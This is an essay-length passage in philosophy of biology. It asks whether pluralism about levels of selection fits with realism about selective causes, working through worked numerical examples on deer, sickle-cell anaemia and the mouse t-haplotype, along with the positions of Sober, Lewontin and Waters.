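# Whether pluralism about levels of selection is compatible with realism about selective causes

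## The question and the concepts it needs

Natural selection takes place when some members of a population survive or reproduce better than others because of traits that their offspring inherit. Biologists can often describe a single episode of it at more than one level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with the example of a herd of deer. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow deer and leave more offspring on average, so the herd gets faster over the generations. In this description, selection acts on deer. But a biologist can also describe selection as acting on genes. A version of a gene that makes deer fast leaves more copies than a version that makes them slow, so it spreads. Both descriptions predict the same change in the herd. The question is whether both can also be right about what caused the change, or whether one describes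 the causes and the other only records the result.

The level of selection is the kind of entity on which selection acts, such as a gene, an organism or a group. Philosophers who argue about levels mostly accept the same biology, but they disagree about how many correct causal accounts one selection process can have.

### One herd, counted twice

A gene's place on a chromosome is its locus, and the alternative versions of a gene are its alleles. Deer, like humans, carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the pair an animal carries is its genotype. Fitness is expected success in surviving and reproducing. In the invented herd below, all deer that survive to breed do so equally well, so fitness is a fawn's chance of living that long. One gene affects speed and has a fast allele, F, and a slow allele, S.

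| Genotype | Fawns | Chance of surviving | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| FS | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| SS | 25 | 40% | 10 |

The 100 fawns carry 200 copies of the gene, half of them F. The 60 survivors carry 120 copies, 70 of them F, counting two for each FF deer and one for each FS deer. So F has risen from 50% to about 58% of the copies.

We can also calculate this change by counting alleles instead of deer. Of the 100 copies of F among the fawns, 70 survived, so F has a fitness of 0.7. Of the 100 copies of S, 50 survived, so S has a fitness of 0.5. The new frequency of F is its old frequency times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of all the copies: (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60, or about 58% again.

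The two counts had to agree, because the 0.7 is an average over deer. Half of the F copies were in FF fawns, which had an 80% chance, and half were in FS fawns, which had a 60% chance. Most of the dispute is about whether that average measures something the allele does or only summarizes what happened to the animals.

Selection can be described at more than one level because biological entities are nested. Genes are parts of organisms, and many organisms live in groups, so when a wolf kills a deer carrying two copies of a gene, those copies disappear and the herd loses a member. Someone describing the event at the level of genes, deer or herds will always find something to count. Descriptions at several levels are therefore easy to produce, which is a reason not to be too impressed when they all get the frequencies right.

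### Replicators and interactors

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull cleared up some of the confusion in the early debate about levels of selection. The biologist Richard Dawkins had introduced the word "replicator" for things that get copies made of themselves and "vehicle" for the bodies that carry them. Hull noticed that Dawkins's replicators played two roles, making copies and affecting their own chances of survival, and he gave each role its own name. A replicator passes on its structure directly when it is copied. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes differential replication, meaning that some replicators end up with more copies than others. In the herd, the alleles are replicators and the deer are interactors.

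Groups can be interactors too. If beavers build and maintain a dam together, the dam helps every beaver in the group, including any that did no work. Boucher (2020), in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection*, uses this case to explain common fate, which the beavers share with respect to the dam but not necessarily in other respects.

The observation that genes are what organisms pass on does not settle the level of selection, because it concerns replicators and the levels dispute concerns interactors. Hull's definition does not rule out genes as interactors, since the list of candidate interactors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes single alleles, chromosomes, organisms, groups and whole species.

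The encyclopedia also distinguishes being an interactor from having adaptations in the engineering sense, meaning features that selection has gradually built up. Dark peppered moths became more common when the environment changed in their favour. Selection acted on the moths, but the dark colour already lay within the ancestral range of variation, so selection had not built anything new. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, selection accumulated modifications until the birds had beak shapes that their ancestors lacked. A critic who shows that groups of animals have no group-level "design" has therefore not yet shown that selection never acted on groups.

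### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew the distinction that critics of gene-level explanation have relied on ever since. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he illustrated it with a child's toy. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower from each platform to the next one down. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green.

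A ball's colour perfectly predicts whether it will reach the bottom, but has no effect on the outcome. If the balls were repainted, the small ones would still fall through and the large ones would still get stuck. In Sober's terms, there was selection of green balls but selection for small size.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the two phrases. Selection *for* a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection *of* a trait means only that organisms with the trait have a higher average fitness than organisms without it. Only the first definition mentions causation, and the two phrases also differ logically. If the green balls are the smallest balls, then any true statement about selection *of* the green balls is also true of the smallest balls. This substitution doesn't work for selection *for*, since the toy selects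 for smallness but not for greenness, even though both properties pick out exactly the same balls.

Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose argument implied that in nature there are no facts about which trait selection is for. Fodor had discussed a variant of the toy with round red marbles, square marbles of other colours and round holes, and had conceded that this device sorts for shape. Sober answered that if the workings of a toy can settle what it sorts for, the workings of nature can settle which trait selection is for. Biologists think they have excellent evidence that pests exposed to DDT underwent selection for resistance to it, and on Fodor's view they could never be right about that. This reply seems strong, but it defends realism about which *trait* made the difference, and someone could accept all of it while remaining undecided about levels of selection.

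Sober's toy is an incomplete picture of selection, as Luque points out, because it only filters and nothing in it reproduces. He imagines healthy birds arriving on an island with plenty of food, where one pair digests its food twice as fast and so has more time for breeding. Every bird leaves offspring, yet the fast digesters spread. Luque replaces the toy with a computer game in which a blue ball adds two copies of itself each generation and a red ball of the same size adds one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, and none have died. The game selects for colour, because the program ties the rate of copying to colour. Being green had no causal role in Sober's toy because of how that toy works, but colour can have one under a different mechanism. The distinction between selection of and selection for therefore still applies when nothing is filtered out.

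Suppose that in the herd, an allele for a pale tail sits right beside every copy of F on the chromosome and beside no copy of S, and that tail colour doesn't affect survival. The pale-tail allele then also goes from 50% to 58%, and its fitness, calculated in the same way, is also 0.7. The calculation is correct, but there was no selection for pale tails. So even when we consider only genes, a correct fitness value doesn't show that anyone has found a cause.

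Unlike the pale-tail allele, F makes a difference to survival, through the deer's speed. A fawn with S in place of F would grow up slower. The toy separates two properties of the same ball, one of which has no effect. In the herd, the allele and the speed both have effects, and they belong to different levels. Applying the "selection of" label to the gene-level story therefore requires an argument beyond the toy.

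### Agreement about bookkeeping

In this debate, bookkeeping means correctly tracking and predicting changes in frequency, whether or not one has identified their causes. Nearly everyone is a pluralist about bookkeeping. The biologist David Sloan Wilson reports in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) that authors once felt obliged to declare that their work did not invoke group selection. He writes that it is now almost obligatory to acknowledge that the theories meant to replace group selection were different ways of accounting for the same causal processes. This relation is usually called equivalence.

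The biologists Lee Dugatkin and Hudson Kern Reeve argued in 1994 that if a single condition on allele frequencies can represent selection on genes, on individuals and on groups, then these cannot be fundamentally different things. In *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection* (2003), the philosopher Robert A. Wilson calls that inference fallacious, because equations capture only some aspects of a process and need extra assumptions before they describe anything in particular. He compares them with the rules of decision theory, which apply to people, organisations and insect societies without implying that a firm and an ant colony are the same sort of thing.

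He is right that shared mathematics doesn't prove sameness, but it is less clear how much this undermines his targets. The decision-theory example applies one formalism to several subject matters, whereas Dugatkin and Reeve describe one population, with one set of births and deaths, in two ways. In their case, the fact that equations leave things out shows only that there *could* be a causal difference the equations miss, and someone still has to say what that difference is.

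### The positions

Realism about selective causes is the view that statements about what caused a selective change are true or false independently of our interests. In passages that Boucher quotes, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould calls his own realism old-fashioned and treats Darwin's organism-centred theory and a theory with many levels as rivals, one true and the other false.

That last step goes beyond realism by adding monism, the view that each selection process has one correct account of the level or levels at which selection acts. Gould was both a realist and a monist. The two views are easy to confuse because it is natural to think that if there is a fact about causes, only one account of them can be correct. The whole dispute depends on whether that inference is right.

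Unit pluralism is the view that selection really acts on different kinds of entity in different cases, or on several at once. Robert Wilson, who coined the term, gives Sober and David Sloan Wilson as his example. They hold that selection can act on genes, individuals and groups, often in opposite directions, and that none of these levels is generally more basic than the others.

A unit pluralist can be a monist, because believing in group selection does not make someone a model pluralist. If the beavers who skip the building work do better than their neighbours, while groups with many builders do better than groups with few, a monist can say that individual selection works against building and group selection works in favour of it. This is a single account that includes two levels, just as a single account of a falling leaf can include both gravity and air resistance. But a monist can't accept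 that a rival account, in which selection acts only on individual beavers and the group is merely part of each beaver's surroundings, is *equally* correct about the causes.

Model pluralism is the view that one selection process can be correctly described by models that place selection at different levels. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a version of it in 2002. They showed how to define the quantities in a model built around individuals in terms of those in a model built around groups, and vice versa, and they recommended switching between the two. Dawkins had earlier compared the views from the gene and from the organism to a Necker cube, an unchanging line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations. But as Boucher notes, Dawkins counted selection among groups as a separate process and thought the evidence for it was poor.

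Conventionalism goes further and holds that the choice of level is a matter of convenience and not of fact. Dugatkin and Reeve are conventionalists in this sense, because they describe claims that set individual selection against group selection as empirically empty. Model pluralism and conventionalism are different positions if two models can each be true of real causes, although many people on both sides of the debate treat them as one. A model pluralist who thinks two models can both be true in this way can hold that neither is the only correct one without holding that the choice between them is merely a matter of convenience.

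Sober and David Sloan Wilson are hard to classify. They say they accept both kinds of pluralism, but they also insist that whether group selection occurred is a factual matter, and they reject redescriptions in terms of individuals because averages obscure the separate causes. Boucher concludes that their model pluralism is really monism, and that everyone has to choose between realism and genuine model pluralism.

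The dispute grew out of a 1988 paper by the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher, "The Return of the Gene". They argued that there is "no privileged way to segment the causal chain" in a selection process, so several representations of its causal structure can be equally good, with none better. They called this a kind of instrumentalism and were willing to say that "targets of selection" do not exist. C. Kenneth Waters (1991), in "Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection", accepted their pluralism but tried to preserve realism about selective causes. He argued that realists had been wrong to assume that there is only one correct way to identify selective forces and their levels.

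## The objection that gene-level fitness is only bookkeeping

The biologist George C. Williams gave an early defense of gene-level selection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), where he presented it as the better account rather than one option among several. He admitted that an allele's effects depend on the environment and on other genes, often in complicated ways. But he reasoned that in any given population at a given time, replacing one allele with another must have some average effect on fitness. Biologists can express that average as a selection coefficient, which measures how much better or worse one allele does than its alternative, and they can do the same at every other locus. If alleles always have such coefficients, and these are enough to predict evolution, then it seems unnecessary to suppose that selection usually acts on anything larger.

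Richard Dawkins made a similar case in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with a story about a rowing coach. The coach races random crews drawn from a pool of rowers, then picks the people who were most often in winning boats. A good rower sometimes loses because the rest of the crew is weak, but over many races that bad luck averages out. Dawkins then supposed that some rowers speak only English and others only German, and that mixed crews do badly because they can't communicate. If most of the pool speaks English, the German speakers will usually be in mixed boats and will usually lose, so the coach will end up with an English-speaking crew. He chose only individuals with good records, though he may seem to have chosen the crew for its shared language. In the same way, Dawkins thought, genes that work well together can accumulate even though selection acts on them one at a time.

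The same story can make a reader suspicious of averages. A strong rower from Hamburg has a poor record in that pool but would have a good one in a mostly German pool. His record is accurate and can help the coach predict races, but it is an odd measure of how well he rows.

Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this kind of objection against Williams and Dawkins in "Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection" (1982). They accepted that biologists can calculate a fitness for each allele whenever selection occurs, but denied that these numbers always describe causes. Where selection acts on whole genotypes, they argued, the allele fitnesses are artifacts, meaning that they are effects of the process rather than causes of it. The philosopher William Wimsatt had made a related objection in 1980, when he described gene-level models as genetic bookkeeping. Calculating the next generation's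 allele frequencies usually requires knowing how well larger units such as genotypes do, so on his view the gene-level figures are only a record of a process that happens at a higher level.

### Sickle-cell selection in numbers

The standard test case is sickle-cell anaemia. The normal allele, A, codes for normal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the allele S codes for an abnormal form. People with two copies of S (SS) develop severe anaemia. People with one copy of each allele (AS) usually don't, and they resist malaria better than people with two copies of A (AA), so they do best where malaria is common. Suppose that fitness is a child's chance of surviving to adulthood, and that it is 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

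Let p be the frequency of A and q the frequency of S, so that p + q = 1. If people have children together without regard to this gene, then the other copy in the same child is A with probability p and S with probability q, whichever allele we start from. A copy of A therefore has a probability p of being in an AA child and a probability q of being in an AS child. Averaging over the two possibilities gives the fitness of each allele:

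W_A = 0.9p + q

W_S = p + 0.2q

The numbers on the right are all genotype fitnesses, as the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, points out about the general version of the first formula. Here are the results for three frequencies of A:

| Frequency of A | W_A | W_S | Effect on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.992 | becomes more common |
| 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.911 | stays the same |
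| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | becomes less common |

The middle row is the equilibrium. Allele frequencies stop changing when the two alleles have the same fitness, so 0.9p + q = p + 0.2q. This simplifies to 0.8q = 0.1p, so p is eight times q. Since p + q = 1, p is 8/9, or about 0.889, and either formula gives a fitness of 0.911. S spreads when it is rarer than at equilibrium and declines when it is more common, so the population returns to equilibrium after a disturbance.

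A count of children makes the situation at equilibrium easier to see:

| Genotype | Births | Survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6,400 | 5,760 | 640 |
| AS | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| SS | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The newborns have 14,400 copies of A, of which 13,120 survive, and 1,800 copies of S, of which 1,640 survive. Each allele loses about 8.9% of its copies, so A makes up 88.9% of the total both before and after. Someone who had only the two allele fitnesses would have no reason to think that selection was occurring. Yet 720 children have died, and none of them had the mixed genotype. When the survivors have children, the alleles combine in the same proportions as before, and the same pattern of deaths recurs in the next generation.

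This is the most persuasive part of Sober and Lewontin's case. The genotypes always differ in fitness, even at equilibrium, but the alleles have the same average fitness exactly when the opposing effects cancel out.

### Whether every average is an artifact

Allele fitnesses are averages, but that alone does not make them artifacts. The fitness of 0.9 for AA is an average too. Perhaps half of the AA children live near a swamp and have an 80% chance of surviving, while the other half live in dry hills and all survive. Genotype fitnesses average over villages, diets and thousands of other genes. If averaging were enough to make a number mere bookkeeping, the genotype model would also be bookkeeping, and Sober and Lewontin wanted to say that it gets the causes right.

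The fact that allele fitnesses change with frequency also does not show that they are only bookkeeping. In the first table, W_S falls from 0.992 to 0.6 as S becomes more common, while the chances of each kind of child stay fixed. But some harmless butterflies are protected by looking like poisonous ones, and this works better when the mimics are rare, because birds then meet more of the poisonous kind and learn to avoid the pattern. Biologists do not infer from this frequency dependence that wing patterns have no effect on survival.

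The two cases differ because the frequency of mimics changes how birds behave, whereas the frequency of S only changes which allele a given copy is likely to sit beside. Still, a defender of gene-level selection can answer that the neighbouring allele is part of the environment, just as the birds are. The critics therefore needed a more general reason to treat an allele's average fitness differently from a genotype's, and they took one from the theory of causation.

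### The same-direction requirement

Most causes in biology only make their effects more likely. Many smokers never get lung cancer, so philosophers who want to say that smoking causes it usually start from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. That idea needs a restriction. In the herd of deer, the allele for a pale tail went with a higher chance of surviving, but only because it always sat next to the allele for speed. If a biologist compared deer with the same speed alleles but different tails, she would find no difference in survival. The probabilities therefore have to be compared within a background, meaning a set of cases in which the other relevant causes are the same.

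A factor may have different effects in different backgrounds. Sober and Lewontin's objection assumes that a cause must raise the chance of its effect in at least one background and lower it in none. In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, Waters calls this the "Pareto-style requirement", by analogy with economics, where a change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Philosophers of causation call the general idea contextual unanimity, and they also discuss a stricter version that requires the cause to raise the chance in every background.

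The relevant background for a single copy of a gene includes the other copy in the same animal or person. The table below shows how the chance of surviving changes when we replace one copy and leave the other alone.

| Replacement | The other copy is the same as the new one | The other copy is the same as the old one |
|---|---|---|
| F for S in the deer | rises from 60% to 80% | rises from 40% to 60% |
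| S for A in the malaria case | falls from 100% to 20% | rises from 90% to 100% |

The allele for speed meets the requirement because it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival whichever allele it is paired with. The sickle-cell allele fails because it adds 10 points when paired with an A but subtracts 80 when paired with an S. The normal allele has the opposite effects, so by this requirement neither the sickle-cell allele nor the normal one is a cause of survival.

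The objection is therefore narrower than the word "bookkeeping" suggests. The table doesn't rule out a causal reading of the gene-level account of the deer, and the requirement still allows alleles to be causes when they act directly. In meiotic drive, for example, an allele gets into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs, and Lloyd, a critic of gene-level pluralism, counts the genes themselves as interactors in such cases. Sober and Lewontin were arguing against the claim that selection *always* acts on single genes, which one good counterexample is enough to refute.

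### Waters's criticism of the requirement

In reply, Waters rejected the requirement as false, along with monism. He concluded that philosophers had to revise how they think about probabilistic causation.

Applying the requirement to organisms shows the trouble with it. Suppose peppered moths live in a region where half the trees are black with soot and half are pale with lichen, and a moth is equally likely to settle on either. A dark moth has a 60% chance of surviving among the sooty trees and a 30% chance among the pale ones. A light moth has a 30% chance among the sooty trees and a 50% chance among the pale ones. On average, 45% of dark moths survive and 40% of light moths do, so dark moths will spread. But dark colour lowers the chance of surviving on pale trees, so the requirement implies that it isn't a cause of survival in this region and that there is no selection for it.

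I doubt that any biologist would accept this.

A biologist would say that birds eat the moths they can see, that colour affects survival on both kinds of tree, and that the details require looking at each kind of tree separately. Defenders of gene-level selection can treat the sickle-cell case the same way, by sorting the copies of an allele according to the allele each is paired with.

The requirement also has odd results outside biology. John Dupré raised a counterexample in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* summarizes. Suppose carriers of a very rare gene become less likely to get lung cancer if they smoke. By the requirement, smoking would then not be a cause of lung cancer, but it is hard to believe that discovering such a gene would lead anyone to withdraw the claim that it is. Dupré returned to the point in *Probabilistic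 Causality* (1990), using an imaginary case in which smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average. The figure is an average because the size of the effect will differ from person to person.

In replying to the philosopher Ellery Eells, Dupré addressed the complaint that his arguments concerned how people infer causes and not what causation is. A defender of the requirement can go further and say that, if the rare gene existed, the accurate statement would be that smoking causes cancer in most people and prevents it in a few. That seems reasonable, but it does little to support the bookkeeping charge. The matching statement about S is that it promotes survival next to an A and reduces it next to another S, and an allele with two opposite effects still has effects. At most, the requirement shows that "does S promote survival?" has no single answer for the whole population.

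Dupré himself proposed asking whether a factor raises the chance of its effect on average, in a sample that fairly represents the population. This standard supports Williams more than one might expect. When people have children together without regard to the gene, copies of A and copies of S are paired with the same mix of alleles, much as the two arms of a randomized trial have the same mix of patients. The difference between the allele fitnesses, W_S − W_A, is then 0.1p − 0.8q, which is exactly the average of the two effects in the table, weighted by how common each background is. The allele averages therefore measure a causal effect here, although only an average one. If relatives often had children together, copies of S would be paired with other copies of S more often than copies of A are, and the difference would confound the allele's effect with that of the allele it is paired with.

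The average standard has its own problem at equilibrium, where 0.1p − 0.8q is zero. It implies that S has no effect on survival in a population where S protects some children from malaria and kills others, because the average is zero whether S has no effect or has two large effects that cancel out.

Twardy and Korb, in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, reject contextual unanimity for a different reason. They think philosophers have wrongly expected it to serve the purpose of objective homogeneity, the condition that no further relevant factor divides a background into parts with different probabilities. On this view, a cause may raise the probability of its effect in some backgrounds and lower it in others, provided the backgrounds are divided finely enough. They combine homogeneity with a causal reading of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another.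 Their argument does not establish that alleles are the causes in the sickle-cell case, but it removes the reason for thinking that a reversal of effect disqualifies them.

### What Sober gave up

Waters later wrote that Sober had given up this line of argument. If he did, it was after *The Poverty of Pluralism*, his 1990 reply to Sterelny and Kitcher, in which he still maintained that their criticisms of his proposal were mistaken and that they had misunderstood the biological question about units of selection. In 1994 he and David Sloan Wilson reviewed the debate in *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem*. Sober did not become a gene-level pluralist, though. The arguments he later made with Wilson rely on a different objection, to averaging across groups.

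Giving up the requirement also weakens the original objection less than it might seem, because the objection never depended on it entirely. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg had accused Sober and Lewontin of confusing a causal theory with a mathematical model. In *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism* (1983), they answered that he had it backwards, since this was the mistake they had found in Williams and Dawkins. Their main point, they wrote, was that being able to represent evolution with selection coefficients for single genes does not show that those coefficients identify what selection acts on. Someone can accept that without holding any particular theory of causation.

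A second population, in which the gene has no effect, makes the point without the same-direction requirement. Every child there has a 91.1% chance of surviving, whatever its genotype. If A again has a frequency of 0.889, both alleles have a fitness of 0.911 and their frequencies stay the same apart from chance. The sickle-cell population at equilibrium has the same gene-level numbers, which give the same correct prediction, but only the sickle-cell population is undergoing selection.

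Now suppose that migration raises the frequency of A to 0.95 in both populations. In the population where the gene does nothing, S stays at 5%. In the sickle-cell population, W_A is now 0.905 and W_S is 0.96, so S rises to about 5.3% in the next generation and keeps rising towards 11.1%. The two populations differed causally all along, but the allele fitnesses at equilibrium did not reflect this difference.

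This doesn't show that a gene-level model has to leave out the causes. Someone who keeps the full formulas for W_A and W_S, and not just their values at one moment, can predict the return to equilibrium and tell the two populations apart. A genotype model that predicts every frequency correctly could also miss the causes, for instance if the gene it tracks were merely located next to the one that affected fitness. Sober and Lewontin were right that predictive success alone does not show that a model identifies causes, but it takes a further argument to show that the causes in the sickle-cell case belong to genotypes and not to alleles. The formulas contain the numbers 0.9, 1 and 0.2, and the arithmetic is the same whether these describe how children with different genotypes fare or how an allele fares when paired with different alleles.

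## Waters's case that both models of sickle-cell selection are true

Waters agreed that the sickle-cell case seems to count against gene-level selection. Allele frequencies change according to how well each *pair* of alleles does, so selection appears to act on the pairs. But he thought the case against the gene-level account also relied on an assumption that realists had rarely examined. According to *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, they assume that every selection process has "a uniquely correct identification of the operative selective forces" and of the level at which each one acts. If this is true, showing that selection acts on genotypes in the malaria case also shows that it doesn't act on alleles. Waters thought it was false.

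### Where the environment begins

Fitness is always relative to an environment. A thick coat helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in a desert. So a biologist who builds a model of selection has to decide which things are under selection and what counts as their environment.

Hermit crabs, for example, live in empty snail shells. Suppose that crabs with large claws survive better in heavy shells, and crabs with small claws survive better in light ones. One biologist treats the shells as part of the environment and says that selection favours large claws in one environment and small claws in another. A second biologist treats a crab and its shell as a unit and says that four kinds of unit compete in a single environment, the beach. Both record the same deaths, and it is hard to think of any further fact about the beach that would show that either biologist had put the boundary between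 unit and environment in the wrong place.

Waters applies this idea to chromosomes. In the genotype model, selection acts on a pair of alleles, and the environment is everything outside the pair. In a gene-level model of the kind Williams suggested, selection acts on a single allele, and its environment, called the genic environment, is everything outside that allele, including the other copy of the gene in the same person. Sterelny and Kitcher used the same division in their 1988 paper, writing that alleles "form parts of one another's environments". Lloyd traces this form of pluralism to Waters's 1986 doctoral dissertation.

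### The sickle-cell population, sorted by environment

In the malaria case, a copy of the gene can be in either of two genic environments. Beside an A, a copy of S has a fitness of 1 and a copy of A has a fitness of 0.9, so selection favours S. Beside an S, a copy of A has a fitness of 1 and a copy of S has a fitness of 0.2, so selection favours A.

If alleles pair at random, as before, a fraction p of each allele's copies are paired with an A and a fraction q with an S. Weighting each allele's two fitnesses by these fractions gives the averages W_A and W_S, which Sober and Lewontin had called artifacts. Waters can accept that an average is only a summary, because his causal claims are about the two environments it averages over.

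This matters most at equilibrium, where the averages hide the selection. The 8,100 newborns carry 16,200 copies of the gene. The table sorts these copies by their neighbours and gives the number of each kind among the newborns and among the survivors.

| Genic environment | Copies of A | Copies of S | S as a share of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside an A | 12,800 → 11,520 | 1,600 → 1,600 | 11.1% → 12.2% |
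| Beside an S | 1,600 → 1,600 | 200 → 40 | 11.1% → 2.4% |
| Both together | 14,400 → 13,120 | 1,800 → 1,640 | 11.1% → 11.1% |

The bottom row shows no change, but in the other rows selection works in opposite directions. S becomes more common beside A and much less common beside S. These changes cancel out because the first environment is eight times as large as the second.

Sorting the copies by environment also distinguishes this population from the one that has the same allele fitnesses but in which the gene does nothing. In that second population, S stays at 11.1% in every row, apart from chance variation. A gene-level theorist can therefore tell the two populations apart without waiting for migration to disturb them.

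Inside each environment, S also has an effect in only one direction, which removes most of the trouble with the same-direction requirement.

Biologists already reason like this about ordinary habitats, and Waters cites a 1953 paper by the geneticist Howard Levene on genetic equilibrium in populations that occupy more than one ecological niche. If an allele helps plants on the wet side of a valley and harms them on the dry side, a botanist will say that selection favours it on one side and opposes it on the other, even in years when its overall frequency doesn't change. The sickle-cell case differs because each extra copy of S enlarges the environment in which S does badly, which stops S from spreading further, while the wet side of a valley doesn't grow when more plants carry the allele. But the genic environment is still real, since organisms often alter their surroundings, and biologists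 call grassland the environment of grazing animals even though the animals change it.

### The same facts with three interactors

The genotype model has one environment (a region with malaria) and three interactors (the genotypes AA, AS and SS). In this model, AS children do best because they resist malaria better than AA children and avoid the severe anaemia of SS children.

Both facts also appear in the gene-level model. The advantage of AS over AA is the advantage a copy of S has when paired with an A, and it exists because S changes haemoglobin in a way that protects against malaria. The advantage of AS over SS is the advantage a copy of A has when paired with an S, and it exists because one normal copy is usually enough to prevent the anaemia.

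The two models also make the same predictions about what would happen if the causes changed. Suppose a public health campaign eliminates malaria and the survival of AA children rises from 90% to 100%. In the genotype model, AA and AS children now do equally well, and only SS children are at a disadvantage. In the gene-level model, A and S now do equally well when paired with an A, while S still does badly when paired with another S. Both models predict that the frequency of S will fall from 11.1% to about 10.2% in the next generation and keep falling.

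The two models give the same account of which children die, what they die of and what would save them. But the genotype model describes one selection process acting on pairs of alleles, while the gene-level model describes two processes acting on single alleles. Waters thinks both descriptions are correct, each for its own way of dividing the selected thing from its environment. He concludes that the causes of a single selection process "can be correctly described by accounts which model selection at different levels".

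Waters thinks the two models differ in meaning. In a passage that Lloyd quotes, he points out that an S allele paired with an A may have the same numerical fitness as the genotype AS, but the two numbers need different interpretations. The first is the propensity of a single gene to succeed in a certain genetic environment, while the second is the propensity of a pair of genes to succeed in a less inclusive environment.

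A monist could still object that two of the fitnesses in the gene-level model always match, and that explaining why requires mentioning that the two alleles are in the same child. The genotype model has three fitnesses. The gene-level model has four, because it replaces the fitness of AS children with the fitness of A beside S and the fitness of S beside A. Both of these are 1. If the fitness of AS children fell to 0.95, both would fall to 0.95, because both alleles are lost when a child dies. This favours the genotype model, at least as an explanation. But two alleles in the same body don't always do equally well, and the best-known exception is Waters's hardest case.

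### The t-allele in mice

Some house mice carry a variant of chromosome 17 called the t haplotype, or the t-allele in the philosophical literature. In a male with one t and one normal copy, the t disrupts the tails of the sperm that carry the normal copy, so they swim badly. Around 1960, Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that well over 80% of the sperm from such males carried t, instead of the 50% expected from fair transmission.

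Lewontin and Dunn also found that males with two copies of t were sterile. But t was rarer in wild populations than they expected, even allowing for both effects. They therefore looked at the small groups in which house mice tend to breed. Sometimes every male in a group has two copies of t. The females then have no fertile mates, so the group dies out along with its copies of t. In Lewontin and Dunn's model, selection acts at three levels. It favours t in the competition among a male's sperm, and acts against it when males are sterile and when groups go extinct. Lloyd notes that even Williams accepted this as a case of selection above the level of the organism.

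Waters showed how to build a gene-level model of the same causes by describing an allele's environment in layers. The nearest layer is the other copy of the gene. The next is the sex of the mouse, since t has its unfair advantage only in males. The outermost layer is the group, which either has fertile males or doesn't. The allele's overall fitness is its average fitness across all combinations of these layers, weighted by how common each combination is.

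In a hypothetical example of group extinction, there are 100 groups of ten mice, so each group has 20 copies of the gene. In ten of the groups, all the males are sterile.

| | 90 groups with a fertile male | 10 groups with only sterile males | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of t | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Normal copies | 1,440 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Share of t | 20% | 60% | 24% |

According to a group selectionist, the frequency of t falls from 24% to 20% because the ten groups with the most t die out. According to a gene-level theorist, it falls by the same amount because a copy of t has a 1 in 4 chance of being in an environment where no copy reaches the next generation, compared with 1 in 19 for a normal copy.

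Both theorists could be wrong for the same reason. If females in those ten groups leave at night and mate with males from neighboring groups, the groups don't die out. The group selectionist would then have to give up the claim that extinction works against t, and the gene-level theorist would have to stop treating these groups as a separate, fatal environment. Finding out whether this happens requires observing the mice. Waters himself wrote that the possibility of females being stuck in such groups is as much an issue for one side as for the other.

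The mice fit Waters's account less neatly than the sickle-cell case does. He says that what a group selectionist sees as selection at several levels will appear to a gene-level theorist as "several selection processes being carried out at the same level" in different genetic environments. In the malaria case, one allele does better than the other within each environment, but in the ten doomed groups neither does better, because every copy has a fitness of zero. Extinction works against t only because t is much more likely to be in those groups. That could look like mere correlation, as with the allele for a pale tail that always sat next to the allele for speed.

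A gene-level theorist can reply that t helps to cause these groups' extinction, because if one of the sterile males had a normal copy in place of one of his two copies of t, he would be fertile and the group might survive. This seems right. But the replacement would also save copies of the gene in all the other mice in the group, so the allele's effects extend beyond its own success and the body it is in.

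Later fieldwork shows how much the mice's mating behaviour affects the frequency of t. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, followed a wild population for four and a half years. Males with one copy of t passed it to about 90% of their offspring. The researchers' model predicted that 66% of newborns would have carried t if each female had mated with only one male, but they found it in 11.8% of 3,126 newborns.

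Manser and colleagues explained this by competition between the sperm of different males. Almost half of the 682 litters had more than one father, and they estimated that females had mated with several males in about 61% of cases. A male carrying t competes poorly against a rival because t disables half of his sperm. In earlier laboratory experiments, males with one copy of t fathered only about 11% of the offspring when they competed with males that had none. According to the model, t should eventually disappear from any population in which more than 58% of matings involve several males, and its frequency had indeed been declining since the population was founded.

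A biologist can describe this result at either level. At the level of organisms, males that don't carry t outcompete males that do. At the level of genes, the biologist has to divide the environment of a t in a male according to whether a rival's sperm is present. Without a rival, t gets into about 90% of the pups, compared with a fair share of 50%. With a rival, it gets into about 10% (90% of 11%), compared with a fair share of 25% among the four copies in the two males. So t, like S, does well in one environment and badly in another.

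In this population, embryos with two copies of t die in the womb, so groups full of sterile t males never arise. The study therefore doesn't refute Lewontin and Dunn's explanation for populations where such males exist, but it shows that a low frequency of t is weak evidence for group extinction. Anyone who had added group extinction to a model of these mice to match the observed frequency of t would have been mistaken, whether they called it group selection or a division in the genic environment.

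### Why Waters calls his view realism

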